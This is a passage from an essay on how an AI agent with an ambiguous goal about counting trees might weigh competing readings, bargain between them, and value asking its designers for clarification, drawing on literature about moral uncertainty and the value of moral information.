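The first row contains the random dictator's expected scores. Trunk's delegate wants trunks whatever the designers meant, so for this delegate asking is equivalent to this lottery. The same holds for the other delegates. All three do better under Mixed, so they vote unanimously not to ask. Every rule that respects unanimous preferences, including the Nash bargain and the weighted sum, must also reject asking. On the common scale, asking is worth 0.5 × 6.6 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.1 × (−5.8) = 4.72 to the delegates, compared with 6.4 for Mixed.

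This is a bad result, because the agent has turned down free and accurate information about its own goal. The mistake is in the first row, which counts the trunks that the agent would lose if the designers meant roots, although trunks would not matter in that case. If Trunk is a guess, its score for asking should assume that the designers meant trunks. They would then answer "trunks", and the agent would clone and score 10. The same reasoning gives 10 for Root and 0 for Soil, the highest scores available on each reading. The weighted sum is 0.5 × 10 + 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9, so asking is worth 2.6 points more than Mixed.

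In symbols, with $o_j^*$ as the favourite option of reading $j$, the delegates' total and the total for guesses are

$$\sum_i\sum_j w_i\,w_j\,u_i(o_j^*) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_i w_i\,u_i(o_i^*).$$

The double sum wrongly makes the designers' answer independent of which reading is right. An agent can avoid this error and still bargain. If it adds asking to the menu with scores of 10, 10 and 0, asking is at least as good as every other option on every reading, so the agent doesn't need a common unit to compare scores across readings. The Nash product, with the worst scores as the disagreement point, is 10 for asking and 7.4 for Mixed.

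To decide how much an unreliable or expensive answer is worth, the agent does need a common unit. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord calculate the value of moral information as the expected value of the decision with the information minus its expected value without it. In their example, the head of a foundation has 10 million dollars for either malaria nets or a campaign to free hens from cages. She is 99% sure that freeing hens has no value, and gives a 1% probability to the view that each hen freed is worth a hundredth of a year of healthy human life. The campaign would free so many hens that certainty about their value is worth up to 3.7 million dollars to her. If studying the philosophical arguments gave her the right answer 90% of the time, it would still be worth 2.3 million. At 70% it would be worth nothing, because she would buy nets whatever she concluded.

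The tree example behaves the same way. If the designers name the right reading 80% of the time and otherwise name either wrong one with equal probability, asking is worth 1.4 points instead of 2.6. At 60% accuracy it is worth 0.44, and below about 43% it is worth nothing, because the agent would choose Mixed after any answer. But if soil damage really is a hundred times greater, a reliable answer is worth 9 points, since the agent would otherwise do nothing. A strained reading with enormous stakes is therefore a strong reason to ask, and asking may be a better response than shrinking its stakes.

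Plant favours internal bargaining but recognises that it has trouble with moral information. In his example, a philanthropist has 40% credence in theory A and 60% in theory B, and suspects that studying ethics would leave her at 50% in each. Her credences determine how her resources are split between the sub-agents for A and B, so A's sub-agent should want her to study and B's should not. (Plant has this the wrong way round.) The example has another flaw, because if she expects her credence in A to rise to 50%, she should raise it now. If she instead expects no change on average, each sub-agent's expected share stays the same. The sub-agents are then indifferent to study if their returns are constant, and opposed to it if returns diminish or if they would lose a good compromise, as Trunk, Root and Soil would lose Mixed.

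Plant suggests adding undecided sub-agents who might form a view. In the tree example, an undecided delegate would give the readings weights of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and would value asking at 9 and Mixed at 6.4. But it can only calculate these values by adding scores across the readings, which requires the common unit that bargaining was meant to avoid. Its reasoning would also be enough to choose an option without the other delegates.

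The philosopher Jennifer Carr proposes a method that doesn't compare theories. The agent distributes its credence over how valuable each option is, whatever makes it so, and picks the option with the highest expected value. In the tree example, it might give credence 0.5 to Mixed being worth 8, 0.4 to 7 and 0.1 to −4. Asking the designers is then like taking a measurement. Aboodi agrees that this works once the candidate values share a unit, but observes that Carr gives no example of somebody reaching such credences justifiably, and that dropping the word "theory" would not help Extani*. Anchors can supply what is missing, because the agent can ask the designers how many solitary oaks the mixed plan is worth to them. They could answer without having heard of the three readings, and if they said "five", the agent would learn that none of its guesses was quite right.

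### When the designers had no intention

The person who wrote "more trees" may never have thought about trees that share roots. If asked what the goal meant for aspens, they might choose an answer on the spot, and might have chosen differently the day before. If so, there is no fact for the readings to be guesses about. A weight of 0.5 on Trunk then cannot be the probability that Trunk is right, and the calculation that gave 9 points for asking no longer applies, because it relied on the answer matching the truth.

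Treating readings as parties is more plausible here. If the designer would pick a reading arbitrarily, with the odds given by the weights, then asking the designer to choose really is the random-dictator lottery. The delegates were right to reject that lottery, since Mixed is better on all three readings. The case for letting Soil's large stakes stop all work is also weaker, because it rested on the chance that the designer had meant soil all along, and now there is no such chance. The readings are now several ways of continuing an old goal, and it seems reasonable to choose an outcome that does fairly well on each of the more natural ones. They still share a common unit, because the designer did mean something definite about solitary oaks.

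An agent will often not know whether the designers had an intention to discover. Let $q$ be the probability that they did. If the designers always name a reading when asked, asking is worth $9q+4.72(1-q)$ on the common scale, which is more than 6.4 only if $q$ is above about 39%. The agent can do better by letting them answer that they never considered the matter, and using the mixed method if they say so. Asking is then worth $9q+6.4(1-q)$, which is never less than 6.4. This assumes that designers who had no view will say so, but people often find an intention in hindsight.

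Even here, there are alternatives to the party view. The missing fact might be what the designer would have decided after careful thought. *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons* (Riedener, 2019) takes a position of this kind on moral theories, holding that comparisons between them result from an ideal deliberation by the uncertain person and do not hold independently of it. For a goal, though, careful thought could lead to more than one answer. Or the old goal might give an aspen grove an indeterminate value, anywhere from one tree to forty, as the paper on imprecise scores would allow. That describes the situation accurately but does not settle what the agent should do with the grove. The designer may also have the authority to decide now, in which case the agent should follow the decision as a new instruction, even though it is no evidence of what the old one meant.

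Hughes and Nguyen (2026), in the AAAI symposium paper *The Hard Part Is ∆*, recommend sorting conflicts between an AI system's values before resolving them. Conflicts caused by an ambiguous concept go back for clarification, and genuine moral conflicts go to a rule that the system's governors fixed in advance. To tell faulty measurement from moral conflict, they ask, "Would better measurement collapse this conflict?" For Trunk and Root the answer is no, since studying woods cannot settle which to count. Used alone, the test would send the case to the fixed rule, even though asking the designers might settle it. Their table of conflict types lists ambiguity separately, but none of the five cases in their benchmark tests it.

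Hughes and Nguyen's fixed rule first excludes forbidden actions, then maximises the range-normalised sum. They describe the normalisation as provisional. In the tree example it picks Mixed even if the soil damage is a hundred times worse, so it is better kept for cases where neither anchors nor designers can supply a unit. When a small change in the weights would reverse a decision, they say the system should meet a minimum standard on every value, admit that the matter is unsettled, and offer people a short list or pass the decision up. In the tree example, moving a weight of 0.09 from Trunk to Root is enough to put Seed ahead of Mixed. The agent would then show the designers both plans, and they could choose between them without first deciding what they had meant by a tree.
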